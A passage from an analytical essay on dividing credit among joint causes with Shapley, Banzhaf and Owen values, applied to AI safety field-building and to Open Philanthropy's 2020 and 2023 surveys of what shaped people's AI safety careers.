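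The *Banzhaf value*, which people often use to measure voting power, violates efficiency instead. It is the average of what a cause adds to each possible set of the other causes, with every set weighted equally. The idea adds 0 alone, 0 to the person, 60 to the institution and 100 to both, so its value is 160/4 = 40. The institution also gets 40 and the person gets 10. These add up to 90, which leaves 10 of the 100 unassigned. Scaling the values up to total 100 gives 44.4, 11.1 and 44.4, which are close to the Shapley shares in this case but follow from a different convention.

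### When every order agrees

In the safety project, the idea and the institution can each get from 0 to 100 in credit, and the person from 0 to 40, depending on the order in which the causes are added. These ranges shrink to single numbers if and only if the causes are additive.

If causes are additive, each adds the same amount whichever others are present, so it adds that amount in every order. Conversely, suppose that each cause adds the same amount in every order. For any cause i and any set S of the others, there is an order in which the members of S arrive first and i comes next, so i adds the same amount to S as it does in every other order. Since this holds for every i and S, the causes are additive.

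In the story where Nadia, the published method and the laboratory work separately, all six orders give 20 flaws to Nadia, 10 to the method and 30 to the laboratory, so any way of weighting the orders would give the same shares. In the story where they work only together, whichever comes last gets all 60. Each one's credit therefore ranges from 0 to 60 depending on the order, which the average of 20 each doesn't show. Anyone who publishes Shapley shares could print this range next to each share. The wider the range, the more the share depends on the averaging rather than on the facts.

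### One institution or two

Suppose the institution in the safety project is really two bodies, a laboratory and a company that supplies its computers, and the project needs both. The history is the same, but the first 60 units now depend on three causes and the other 40 on four. The idea therefore gets 60/3 + 40/4 = 30, each of the two bodies also gets 30, and the person gets 10. Together the two bodies get 60, while the single institution got 43.3.

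Under the Shapley value, an organisation could increase its credit by more than a third by splitting into two legal bodies, as long as the project still needed both. The Banzhaf value avoids this problem because each body gets 20, which keeps their total at 40. But the split also lowers the idea's value from 40 to 20 and the person's from 10 to 5.

Sempere found the same effect in an invented vaccination campaign. An Indian state with 10 million people spends $60 million and vaccinates 30% of them. A charity spends $100,000 on reminders, and the rate rises to 35%. The reminders are useless without the government's programme, so the Shapley value splits the extra 500,000 vaccinations equally and the charity gets credit for 250,000. If the government consists of ten agencies, all necessary, eleven parties share the 500,000 and the charity's credit falls to 45,454. Its cost per vaccination rises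 from $0.40 to $2.20, although its work is the same. The charity's but-for effect is 500,000 vaccinations, at $0.20 each, however many agencies there are.

The charity still looked cheaper than the government under both groupings, which Sempere found somewhat reassuring. Other comparisons could easily reverse when the grouping changes, because a project's credit depends on how many necessary partners the analyst lists.

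The *Owen value* is one way to keep a group's share stable. It averages only over the orders in which the group's members arrive consecutively. Four causes can arrive in 24 orders, and the laboratory and the computer company arrive consecutively in 12 of them. Averaging over those 12 gives the pair 43.3 again, or 21.7 each, and returns the idea to 43.3 and the person to 13.3.

This solves the problem only if we already know the right groups. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) shows that axioms like Shapley's determine a single way to divide credit among groups once the groups are fixed. The table below applies the Owen value to other pairs.

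| Treatment of the causes | Idea | Person | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate causes | 43.3 | 13.3 | 43.3 |
| Institution as two separate bodies | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Institution as two bodies in one group | 43.3 | 13.3 | 43.3 |
| Idea and person in one group | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Person and institution in one group | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Idea and institution in one group | 40 | 20 | 40 |

Each grouping could be reasonable. A historian might group the idea with the person who wrote the paper that introduced it, or the person with the institution where she worked for her whole career. The best reason for a grouping is evidence that its members tend to be present or absent together. If the computer company exists only to serve the laboratory, a row with one and not the other describes a situation that is very unlikely. An independent regulator and a laboratory have no such tie, and the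 fact that both are institutions is a poor reason to group them. A claim that "people" deserve some percentage of the credit for AI safety's influence is also weak, because the percentage depends on whether the list contains one entry for people or fifty.

### Credit for causes that nobody needed

The Shapley value looks most attractive when causes can substitute for one another. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time, and if either had never lived, the other would still have invented it. Each therefore has a but-for effect of zero, and Sempere objected that this leaves nobody with any credit for calculus. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit.

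The Shapley value treats harm the same way. Sempere imagined ten people who each replicate and release GPT-2, a language model whose full version OpenAI at first held back. The first release does all the damage, which he put at 10 million units. Each person can truthfully say that the other nine would have released it anyway, so each one's counterfactual harm is zero. The Shapley value assigns each of them 1 million units, which seems a better basis for blame.

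But the Shapley value gives credit even to causes that did nothing. In another of Sempere's cases, the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) spends $1 million on bed nets. If it had not, Britain's Department for International Development would have spent $500,000 on them, money for which the department has no other use. AMF gets $750,000 of credit and the department gets $250,000, though it bought no nets. This is causal preemption, with the department as the backup. The department's readiness to pay made AMF's donation less important, which is a good reason to lower AMF's but-for effect but a strange reason to give the department credit.

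Sempere's hiring example has a similar result. An organisation has one vacancy, several equally qualified people apply, and whoever gets the job will do 100 units of good. None of the applicants has anything else useful to do. Sempere says that with seven applicants the organisation gets 85.71 units and each applicant 2.38, but these figures are for six. With n applicants, the organisation adds 100 units unless it arrives before all of them, which happens in 1/(n + 1) of the possible orders. Its share is therefore n/(n + 1) of the total, so with seven applicants it gets 87.5 units and each applicant gets 1.79.

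The six people who don't get the job receive as much credit as the one who does the work. Symmetry requires this because all seven have the same entries in the value table. For a field with many more qualified applicants than jobs, the calculation suggests that creating a job matters more than being one more applicant for it, but the calculation is a poor guide to what the person who took the job achieved.

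### Using shares to choose

Sempere proposed the rule mainly as a guide to action. He extended the case of Alice and Bob, who choose between one joint project and two separate ones, to twenty people. They can each be an indispensable part of a joint project worth 100 units of good, or each do a separate project worth 10, for a total of 200. If they compare but-for effects, they will again choose the joint project, where each person's effect is 100 rather than 10. Each person's Shapley value is 5 in the joint project and 10 in a separate one, so comparing Shapley values leads them to the better choice.

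An example in a comment on Savoie's post shows both the appeal of the Shapley value and its main weakness. GiveWell can do research for $6, and The Life You Can Save can spend another $6 using it to attract donors. Together the two steps raise $10, but neither raises anything alone. The Shapley value credits each organization with $5, which is less than it spends, so a funder who follows the rule will pay for neither step. That is right if both steps are still undecided, because together they would cost $12 and raise $10. But if GiveWell has already done the research, the second step costs $6 and raises $10, and a funder who credits it with only $5 will turn down a good opportunity.

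The philosopher Toby Ord raised this objection to Sempere's proposal. He suggested applying the Shapley value only to decisions that are still "live" and treating commitments others have already made as background. Once the research is finished, the second step is the only live decision left, so its Shapley value equals its but-for effect of $10. This corrects the decision, but it also gives all the credit to whoever acts last, which Sempere wanted to prevent.

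*Redundancy* causes a different error. In December 2020, Britain, Germany and the United States between them authorised Covid vaccines from AstraZeneca, Pfizer and Moderna. Manheim pointed out that each vaccine looks almost worthless if one imagines history without it, because two other good vaccines remain. He then considered three teams that each have an independent 50% chance of success. A team makes the difference only if it succeeds and the other two fail, which has a 12.5% chance of happening. For the three teams, these chances add up to 37.5%, far below the 87.5% chance that at least one team succeeds. If every team judged itself by the 12.5%, a project well worth funding might get no money. The Shapley value gives each team a third of the 87.5%, or 29.2%.

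A commenter on *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* answered that 12.5% is correct if the other two teams are certain to go ahead, but too low if they might not. The discussion then turned to a case in which a vaccine is worth 8 units and each team costs 2.

| Teams | Expected benefit | Cost | Benefit after costs | Benefit the last team adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
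| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

One or two teams would be best. But when three teams are deciding whether to go ahead, each has a Shapley value of 7/3, or about 2.3, which is more than its cost, so all three do. The Shapley value gives interchangeable teams an equal share of the total benefit, which is an average, but a funder deciding whether to pay for a third team needs to know how much that team would add.

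This is also a problem for Sempere's informal proof that people who each maximise their Shapley value per dollar will together do the most good. Suppose each team could instead use its money to do 2 units of good elsewhere. If two teams worked on the vaccine and the third worked elsewhere, they would produce 6 + 2 = 8 units in total. The third team would still prefer a 2.3-unit share of the credit for the vaccine to the 2 units it could produce elsewhere, but if it joined the vaccine work, the total would fall to 7.

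Defenders of the rule reply that everyone else's choices are rarely fixed when real funders decide. Suppose that each of the ten people who might release GPT-2 would gain 500,000 units of benefit by doing so. If each expects the others to go ahead, each calculates that their own release adds no harm, and releases the model. Together they gain 5 million units and do 10 million units of harm. Someone who expected to be assigned 1 million units of that harm would refuse, because it exceeds their gain. Manheim argued that large funders are in this position repeatedly, because other funders watch what they do and adjust. If each gives only where nobody else will, they all have a reason to wait or to hide their plans.

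That is a serious problem with the way people often use but-for effects, but it doesn't follow that funders should maximise their own shares. If funders can talk to one another, they can agree to bring about the row of the value table with the highest total. The shares may then help them split the costs. If they can't talk, they need to predict how others will respond, and a good estimate of a but-for effect already includes those responses. After a commenter made roughly this case, Manheim accepted that Shapley values were "the wrong tool" and edited the post. He added that telling people to predict one another better doesn't solve the problem of cooperation.

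The dispute is older than Sempere's proposal. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) restates the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 argument. If two people save two lives that neither could have saved alone, and each would have acted whatever the other did, each should think of the action as saving two lives, not one. Parfit illustrates this with a case in which four people are all needed to rescue a hundred, but one of them could leave and save fifty others alone. If the four share credit equally, that person counts 25 lives for staying and 50 for leaving, so they leave, and fifty more people die than if they had stayed.

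Sempere later answered that the Shapley value avoids this mistake if the table includes the fifty lives that the person could save alone. The person then adds 50 lives when arriving first, second or third and 100 when arriving last. The average is 62.5, which is more than 50, so the person stays. This works only because the rescuers know exactly what every combination of them could achieve.

### Rows that nobody has observed

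In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, Côté and Steuwer (2022) doubt that donors often know this. They describe a farmer, Mnemosyne, who wants to clear lumps of hardened magma from her field. Moving a lump takes two people. If she judged the next worker by what the first one achieved, she would never hire anybody. The Shapley value avoids this by crediting each of two workers with half a lump.

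So they think the rule is right in principle for benefits that come all at once when enough people contribute, but they object that using it requires knowing what groups that have never existed would produce. Mnemosyne knows that two people can lift a lump, but a charity that wants to end a harmful custom doesn't know how many families must abandon it before the rest follow. Past cases are few and may not be similar enough to help. Footbinding existed only in China, so nobody there could have estimated the threshold from other countries' experience.

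This ignorance is sometimes harmless when dividing credit for a past success. If a hundred interchangeable families ended a custom, each gets a hundredth of the credit whether the threshold was 30 or 80. The ignorance matters when the contributors differ, or when a donor wants to know what the next grant will do. Mnemosyne's decision depends on the table more than on the shares. Once she knows that two workers can clear a lump and one can't, she can hire two without calculating anybody's credit.

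Ideas, people and institutions are rarely interchangeable, so the unknown rows matter a great deal in AI safety. In the safety project, the entry of 60 is a guess at what ordinary staff would have achieved without the person. If the guess is x, the person's share is (100 − x)/3, so a guess of 90 gives the person 3.3 and a guess of 20 gives 26.7. Even if everyone accepts the rule, a disagreement about how good the next-best candidate was can therefore change the person's share eightfold.

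The number of rows also doubles with every added cause. Three causes need 8 rows, ten need 1,024 and twenty need more than a million. Researchers can estimate the shares from a sample of orders if they have a model that can fill in any row they need. A historian has no such model and would have to invent most of the entries.

### Shapley values in causal models

Computer scientists do have such models, and they have done much of the recent work on the Shapley value. They often use it to explain a machine learning system's output by dividing that output among the inputs, and the best-known method for this is SHAP. Anyone using SHAP must say what it means for an input to be absent, as a historian must for a cause.

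*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this choice as often the most consequential in the calculation. One approach sets an input to a baseline value and measures how the output changes. Another uses the output that someone would expect after observing only certain inputs. The two agree only when the inputs are independent. Suppose well-funded companies tend both to know an idea and to employ good safety staff. The second approach may then credit the idea with some of what the staff did, because companies that know the idea are more likely to have such staff.

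*Do-Shapley values* use the first approach inside a causal model. To fill in the row for a set of causes, researchers set those causes to their actual values and use the model's equations to predict everything else. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) and *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) both address how to calculate these values, which is hard because there are so many rows.

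Letting other causes respond can change the shares more than the averaging does. In the earlier case, an idea X leads to an institution M, and the total outcome is 2X + 3M + 5XM. Suppose the idea would not have appeared by itself.

| Row | Institution set separately | Institution responds to the idea |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| idea | 2 | 10 |
| institution | 3 | 3 |
| both | 10 | 10 |
| Shapley value of the idea | 4.5 | 8.5 |
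| Shapley value of the institution | 5.5 | 1.5 |

In the last column, supplying the idea also creates the institution, so the idea gets most of the credit. Both columns use the same equations and four axioms. A historian will prefer the last column if they think the institution followed automatically from the idea, and the other if they think founding it was an achievement in its own right.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) applies the value to AI systems that learn by trial and error, to find which of a long series of actions earned a reward. The method compares each action with what a *baseline policy* would have done at that step. The baseline can be random behaviour, a fixed reference policy or whatever the system usually does. The rough equivalents for Nadia are a random hire, a specified colleague and Nadia on an ordinary day, and her work would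 look different compared with each.

Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, accepts the uniqueness theorem but argues that the right comparison depends on who is asking and why. *CAS* (2026) sensibly requires the analyst, before any calculation, to declare the possible actions and a baseline and target level for each. It describes the Shapley formula as "an allocation mechanism". Readers can then reject the baseline without disputing the mathematics.

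*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in how they represent an absent input. In 3,735 case reviews, 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, judged whether cases were risky. None of the eight versions made their decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made them more confident. The shares in this study described a model's inputs rather than the causes of a historical event, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a figure like 43.3% could make a funder more confident about a grant without improving the choice.

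A good causal model doesn't solve the problem of backups either. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank that refuses most women without checking their credit scores. Alice has bad credit, but the bank refuses her without checking her score, so the reason is her gender. SHAP still gives 0.174 of the blame to her credit score and only 0.107 to her gender. A version of SHAP that uses the causal model gives the same figures. The value table gives weight to her bad credit because it is a backup that would probably have led to a refusal if the bank had checked.

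Their own measure is closer to the Halpern–Pearl test, under which SB 53 caused the first state law on frontier AI even though New York had a bill waiting. Their measure sometimes varies Alice's gender while holding fixed the fact that she failed no credit check, and it gives her gender a score of 0.263 and her credit 0.199. Gender now correctly ranks above credit, but credit still gets a large score because the measure averages over several choices of what to hold fixed. The scores also lack the property Sempere most wanted from the Shapley value, since they are not shares of a fixed total.

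*It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) is the most direct challenge to using Shapley shares as rewards. They consider someone who can reach a result by several routes, such as an engineer who can use an existing software library or write a new one. They prove that any rule satisfying efficiency and a weaker form of linearity must base credit only on the route the person took. If the rule also has the null player property, it can reward the person most for the worst choice.

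For example, suppose a researcher can either build a testing tool alone, worth 1 unit, or adopt a colleague's finished tool, worth 100, without adding anything to it. The Shapley value gives the researcher 1 unit for building the new tool and 0 for adopting the better one, so a researcher who wants credit will build the worse tool. Doron-Arad and Mossel also describe a rule that avoids this problem by splitting the value equally among everyone who could have contributed by any route. The researcher would then get 0.5 units for building the new tool or 50 for adopting the colleague's, and would choose the better one. But that rule violates even the weaker form of linearity, and it gives people credit for work that nobody used.

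The theorem doesn't rule out building the alternatives into the value table. Someone could treat the decision to adopt the colleague's tool as a cause and compare it with building the worse tool, which would give the decision a but-for effect of 99. They would then have to show that the researcher would otherwise have built the worse tool.

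## Two surveys that divided credit for AI safety careers

Asking people what influenced them is an easier way to divide credit than calculating Shapley values. The foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, did this in 2020 and 2023. Most of the people it asked worked on catastrophic risks or hoped to, many of them on risks from AI. The outcome being credited is a person's career, and the 2020 survey produced percentages of credit for organisations, people and written works.

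### The 2020 survey

Eli Rose ran the survey with Claire Zabel and published the results in a series of posts, *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021). EA stands for effective altruism and LT for longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future is a moral priority. Open Philanthropy asked advisers, some of whom worked at organisations the survey covered, to name people with especially promising careers. It invited 242 people and got 217 replies. The questionnaire took about three hours, and everyone who finished it earned $200 for themselves or a charity.

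In the first half, respondents wrote down anything since their early teens that had increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar ability and background. Each then chose the four most important. This gave 867 listings, ranging from a single conversation to "my mom".

The second half listed 34 *influences*: organisations, written works, and "discussion platforms" (Rose's term for online forums and local groups). Respondents rated how much each had helped or hindered them, then named the three that had helped most. Open Philanthropy calculated four measures from the responses.

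| Measure | Had respondents seen the list of 34? | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Top factors | no | up to four choices per person |
| Mentions | no | people who brought the item up at all |
| Impact points | yes | ratings, converted into points |
| Top influences | yes | up to three choices per person |

Across the measures, organisations got 60–70% of the credit given to the 34 influences, written works 20–30%, and groups and forums 10–20%.

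### Adding a category

The first measure also counts direct contact with particular people. With "specific people" included, Rose reports a split of roughly 40% for organisations, 30% for people, 15% for written works and 10% for groups and forums. Organisations' share is a third lower than before only because the total now includes people. Without people, the other three figures add up to 65. Dividing each by 65 gives 62%, 23% and 15%, which all fall within the earlier ranges.

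The four categories together received only about 38% of the 867 listings. The rest went to things like a supportive family, an open-minded temperament or "the EA community" in general, and counting those too shrinks every category's share again.

| Category | Without people | With people | With everything respondents listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 62% | 40% | 15% |
| Specific people | – | 30% | 12% |
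| Written works | 23% | 15% | 6% |
| Groups and forums | 15% | 10% | 4% |
| Everything else | – | – | 62% |

(Rose's rounded figures in the middle column add up to 95%.) All three columns describe the same answers, and in each one organisations got between two and three times as many listings as written works. But the percentage for organisations depends on which other categories are counted, so a statement like "organisations deserve 40% of the credit" is only meaningful alongside a list of those categories.

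The categories also don't match ideas, people and institutions very well. A university group is an institution, so counting groups and forums with organisations would give institutions 50%. Books could count as ideas, but Rose credits them to their authors when concluding that Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer had each mattered more to the respondents than some whole organisations. Crediting all written works to people would raise people's share from 30% to 45% and leave ideas with nothing.

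### Points, weights and split credit

To combine ratings, Open Philanthropy gave 1 point for "slightly helped", 3 for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot", and the equivalent negative scores for hindrance. Respondents could use the top rating only three times. If someone ticked both "slightly hindered" and "helped" for the same influence, Open Philanthropy used the average, (−1 + 3)/2 = 1.

The choice of 1, 3 and 10 points can decide which influence ranks first. Suppose one influence helped 12 people "a lot" and another simply "helped" 30. The first gets 120 points and the second 90. On a scale of 1, 2 and 4, the first would get 48 and the second 60. The respondents' answers don't favour either scale, because nobody asked them how many times better "helped a lot" was than "helped".

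Rose and Zabel had thought that a few efforts might turn out to be more than 100 times as valuable as the rest. Instead, the best-scoring influences got about 40 times as many points as the worst, and none got more than 10% of the total. This is evidence against an extreme gap, but not very strong evidence, because the survey's measures would make a steep distribution look flatter than it was. Among positive ratings, the scale didn't let a respondent score one influence more than ten times as high as another, and a top-four list counts a decisive event the same as whatever came fourth.

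Open Philanthropy also weighted the respondents in most of the headline results. Advisers guessed how much good each person's career would do, and the average guess became that person's weight, so one respondent with a weight of 100 counted as much as two with a weight of 50. A funder has a reason to do this, since helping someone who goes on to do more good is worth more. But the weights depend on the advisers' opinions about which work matters. People who had been in the field longer tended to get higher weights, and six respondents with close ties to Open Philanthropy all got the same weight, to avoid the awkwardness of ranking them.

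OpenAI scored well with the weights and much lower without them, because its employees had high weights and tended to say that their employer had helped them do good. They answered before a group of their colleagues left and founded Anthropic, and some might have rated OpenAI differently a few months later.

A third convention splits credit between causes that worked together. When a respondent listed career coaching from 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on doing good through their work, Rose gave half the credit to 80,000 Hours and half to the coach. The Shapley value would give the same split if neither could have helped without the other. If 80,000 Hours had another coach just as good, the coach's but-for effect would be close to zero, though the charity's might still be large. The rule also changes the totals for each channel. If ten people list their coaching, it adds five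 listings to "organisations" and five to "specific people", whereas a rule that credited the employer would add all ten to "organisations".

Similarly, MIRI (Yudkowsky's institute) and the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning skills, each got half the credit for the programmes they ran together. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center, had recommended this split.

### The same influence in different rankings

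Showing respondents a list changed their answers. Local groups came first or tied for first when respondents answered unprompted, but fourth or seventh when they chose from the list. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second on the prompted measures and 13th or 15th on the unprompted ones. Rose advises readers to mostly ignore Open Philanthropy's ranking. The answers weren't anonymous to Open Philanthropy, and some respondents may have been thanking it for grants to others on the list. In that case, the survey counted the same help twice, under both the organisation that provided it and the foundation that funded it.

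Individuals were inconsistent too. Rose looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about 20% had named one of the listed kinds of influence among their top four, but then preferred one from the list that hadn't made their top four. Another weakness is that the unprompted rankings rest on very few answers. The three organisations that came third, fourth and fifth in the unweighted count of top factors were each listed by fewer than 16 people.

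Rose couldn't find a good reason to prefer one measure and recommends giving all four about equal weight. This is a sensible precaution, but all four rely on people's memories of their own lives, and averaging them doesn't remove an error they share.

The results for 80,000 Hours vary even more when other surveys are included. *80,000 Hours spin out announcement and fundraising* (Bowerman, 2023) cites the 2022 EA Survey, which anyone in effective altruism could take. 80,000 Hours also surveyed its own users that year.

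| Who answered | What they said about 80,000 Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's respondents, 2020 | its share of all impact points | 10% at most |
| Open Philanthropy's respondents, 2023 | one of my top four influences | 20% |
| People in effective altruism, 2022 | important for getting me involved | 58% |
| Users of 80,000 Hours, 2022 | the most influential resource for my career | 61% |

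These figures are all consistent with one another. A charity that wanted to look influential could truthfully quote the last, and a critic the first.

### The 2023 survey

Asya Bergal, who makes grants at Coefficient Giving, published the main results of the second survey in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026). Capacity-building means bringing people into a field and training them. The published table covers 329 respondents, who again named their top four influences without seeing a list. They most often named university groups (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%), the EA Global and EAGx conferences (12%), and Yudkowsky's writing (11%).

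These are *rates of mention*, not shares of credit, and converting them to shares requires choosing what to divide by. Each person could name four things, so the rates could add up to 400%. The 25 main entries in the published table have 426 mentions in total, or 129% of the number of respondents. That total excludes answers too rare or too personal to appear in the table.

| Influence | Mentions | Out of 329 respondents | Out of 426 published mentions | Out of 1,316 possible mentions |
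|---|---|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% | 19% | 6% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| EA Global and EAGx | 38 | 12% | 9% | 3% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% | 9% | 3% |

The published mentions allow a rough comparison with 2020. The seven entries for somebody's writing or a blog received 106 of the 426 mentions, or 25%. Written works got 20–30% in 2020, so their share looks stable. University groups alone received 19%, about as much as all groups and forums together in the earlier survey. This may be real growth, since the 2023 answers mostly concern 2020 to 2022, while most of the influences in the first survey dated from 2015 to 2018. But Bergal's team found its respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that recruit people into the field, so a change in who answered could also explain the increase.

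A more useful figure for the funder is that 60% of respondents had in their top four at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. This counts each person once, however many of these they named, whereas adding up the separate rates would count some people more than once. But it still only measures mentions, and some of these respondents might have ended up in the same job without any of the programmes.

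The distinction is easy to overlook. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide to careers in recruiting and training others, cites the result as "over 60%" as evidence that AI safety wouldn't have grown nearly as much without such work. That may well be true, but people can name a programme as important and still be wrong about what they would have done without it.

The same guide comes closer to estimating a but-for effect in its discussion of BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. Nearly 1,000 of BlueDot's former students work full-time in the field. 80,000 Hours estimates that if the courses made each of them 10% more likely to join, BlueDot is responsible for nearly 100 careers. The arithmetic is about right, since 1,000 × (1 − 1/1.1) ≈ 91. However, the 10% is an assumption, and other programmes could be credited with some of the same careers.

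### From a book to Apollo Research

One of several stories in Bergal's post is about Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In his first week at university in 2015, someone handed him Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He later studied machine learning to prepare for work on AI safety. In 2022 a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund paid for safety research alongside his PhD. Early in 2023 he paused the PhD and joined MATS, a training programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. He came to think that the biggest danger was a model that pretends to share its developers' goals, and that nobody was testing for it, so he founded Apollo.

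When Bergal asked what had mattered most, Hobbhahn named five influences, one more than the survey had room for: the people around him who already took AI safety seriously, the personal grants, MATS, the people who encouraged him to start Apollo, and Apollo's first donors. He didn't name the book at the start of the story.

If he had filled in the survey and listed MATS, it would have received one of his four mentions. But he told Bergal that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", and by that account its but-for effect on the founding was 100%. The grants may have been necessary too. He had worried about money and a stable career, and without the grants he might never have reached MATS, so some of their effect would have come through the programme. Evan Hubinger, one of the people who encouraged him, was his mentor at MATS, so without MATS he might also have missed Hubinger's advice.

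The book's influence is the hardest to judge. Without it, Hobbhahn might have heard the same argument from a friend a few months later, or he might have become a cognitive scientist who never thought about AI risk. A percentage for "written works" would be the same in both cases.

A table of mentions counts an influence that gained someone six months the same as one that gained a whole career, and Bergal's other accounts show how much influences can differ. Julian Hazell, who has made grants on AI governance, thinks he would probably have reached that field anyway but that a grant and a fellowship made him useful much sooner. Catherine Brewer guesses that her friends at Oxford got her to take AI safety seriously about six months earlier. Neel Nanda was expecting to go into finance when a call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him to explore AI safety without first being certain about it. He says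 that once he had taken a job at Anthropic and found research that suited him, his staying in the field was "pretty overdetermined", so later encouragement could make little difference.

Some respondents had also helped create the influence they credited. According to Open Philanthropy, a fair number of the people who credited a local group in 2020 had founded or organised it, and some said that running it had drawn them in. In those cases the person and the institution aren't separate causes.

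### The people who never joined

Both surveys went to people already in the field or on their way into it. Rose calls the 2020 results "primarily data about success stories" and says they reveal little about people who started down the path and left it.

This makes it impossible to work out a but-for effect from the answers alone. Suppose 25 of 100 people who entered the field credit a university group. The survey result would be 25% in each of three different cases. If all 25 would have entered without the groups, the groups added nobody, and if none would have, the groups added 25. If 20 of them needed the groups, but the groups also put off 30 students who would otherwise have joined, the field has 10 fewer people because of them.

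The 2020 survey did ask about harm. Negative ratings made up less than 10% of the points for all but a few influences, but people whom an influence had driven away completely did not take the survey. Respondents were more often negative about organisations and writing connected with the rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's work, even though some of these also scored highly for being helpful. Such mixed feelings among people who stayed suggest that others may have left, though nobody knows how many.

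### What funders have done with the answers

The surveys give good evidence that particular programmes, books and friends played some part in many careers. The 2020 answers also showed that Open Philanthropy hadn't overlooked a major influence within the movement. Respondents could write anything they liked in the first half of the survey, and the closest thing to a surprise was the blog *Wait But Why*, which mattered to only a few of them.

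That was enough for one important decision about how a funder should spend its time. In 2022 Claire Zabel wrote in *Update from Open Philanthropy’s Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* that this research and other evidence had made her more confident in the grants her team had already made. The team therefore spent less time evaluating such grants and more time creating new things to fund. Its commitments had grown from about $17 million in 2019 to about $60 million in 2021. For this decision, Zabel needed to know whether the projects were working as a whole, which depends on their joint effect. She didn't need to divide credit between university groups and 80,000 Hours, because she was funding both.

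Choosing between two grants is harder, because Rose didn't adjust the rankings for size or cost, so a large charity could outrank a student group that achieved far more per dollar. The rankings also describe what past spending did on average, and the next dollar may do less. Bowerman used the 2020 results in a fundraising appeal, reporting that 80,000 Hours had tied for first, come fourth or come second depending on the measure. This was a fair account of its standing, but donors still had to guess what another $1.2 million would add.

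Bergal draws the bolder conclusion that many people now being hired for research and policy jobs would do more good by starting organisations that recruit and train others. The surveys support one step of that argument, that programmes can change careers. They don't compare a recruiter's contribution with a researcher's, and Bergal admits to having no rigorous way to do so. Such judgements affect how a lot of money is spent. Coefficient Giving gave more than $400 million for AI safety in 2025 and planned to spend more than $1 billion in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*.

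### Asking about pairs

A better survey would ask what respondents think they would be doing now without each influence, and then without each pair. Suppose two people each name a university group and a careers adviser as influences. The table gives made-up probabilities that each person would have entered the field.

| | With both | Without the group | Without the adviser | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
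| First person | 80% | 70% | 70% | 20% |
| Second person | 80% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

For the first person, the group and the adviser were substitutes. Each has a but-for effect of 10 percentage points, but together they have an effect of 60. For the second person, neither helped without the other, so the effect is 60 for each alone and for both together. A list of top influences looks the same for both people. A funder who closed one programme would lose little of the combined effect if most people resemble the first person, but nearly all of it if most resemble the second.

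The extra questions needn't take long. With four influences, a respondent would answer ten questions, one for each influence and one for each of the six pairs. All 34 influences would make 561 pairs. The survey should also ask about delay, to separate people like Hazell from people who would never have joined. Open Philanthropy came close to this in 2020, when it told respondents that it would ask whether another event could have had a similar effect, but none of its four measures uses the answers.

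People may still be bad at imagining their lives without a friend or a book, and imagining the absence of both is harder. The best check would be to compare them with similar people who missed out. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of publications on hiring and training up to April 2026, found many sources outdated or unreliable and little information on how many trainees stay in the field. It cites a report by MATS that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. If 60% of the applicants MATS narrowly rejected had also done so, the programme's effect on entry would be about 20 percentage points, not 80.

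Such a comparison is practical because many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and the review argues that promising people often miss out for fairly random reasons. A programme could go further and draw lots among the candidates it finds hardest to tell apart. If two programmes did this together, some candidates would get a place on both, some on only one and some on neither. Their average outcomes would fill in all four rows of a value table without relying on anyone's memory. The method would work best for common outcomes such as taking a job in the field. Only about 10% of those MATS alumni founded an AI safety organisation, so measuring an effect on how many people become founders like Hobbhahn would take many more candidates.
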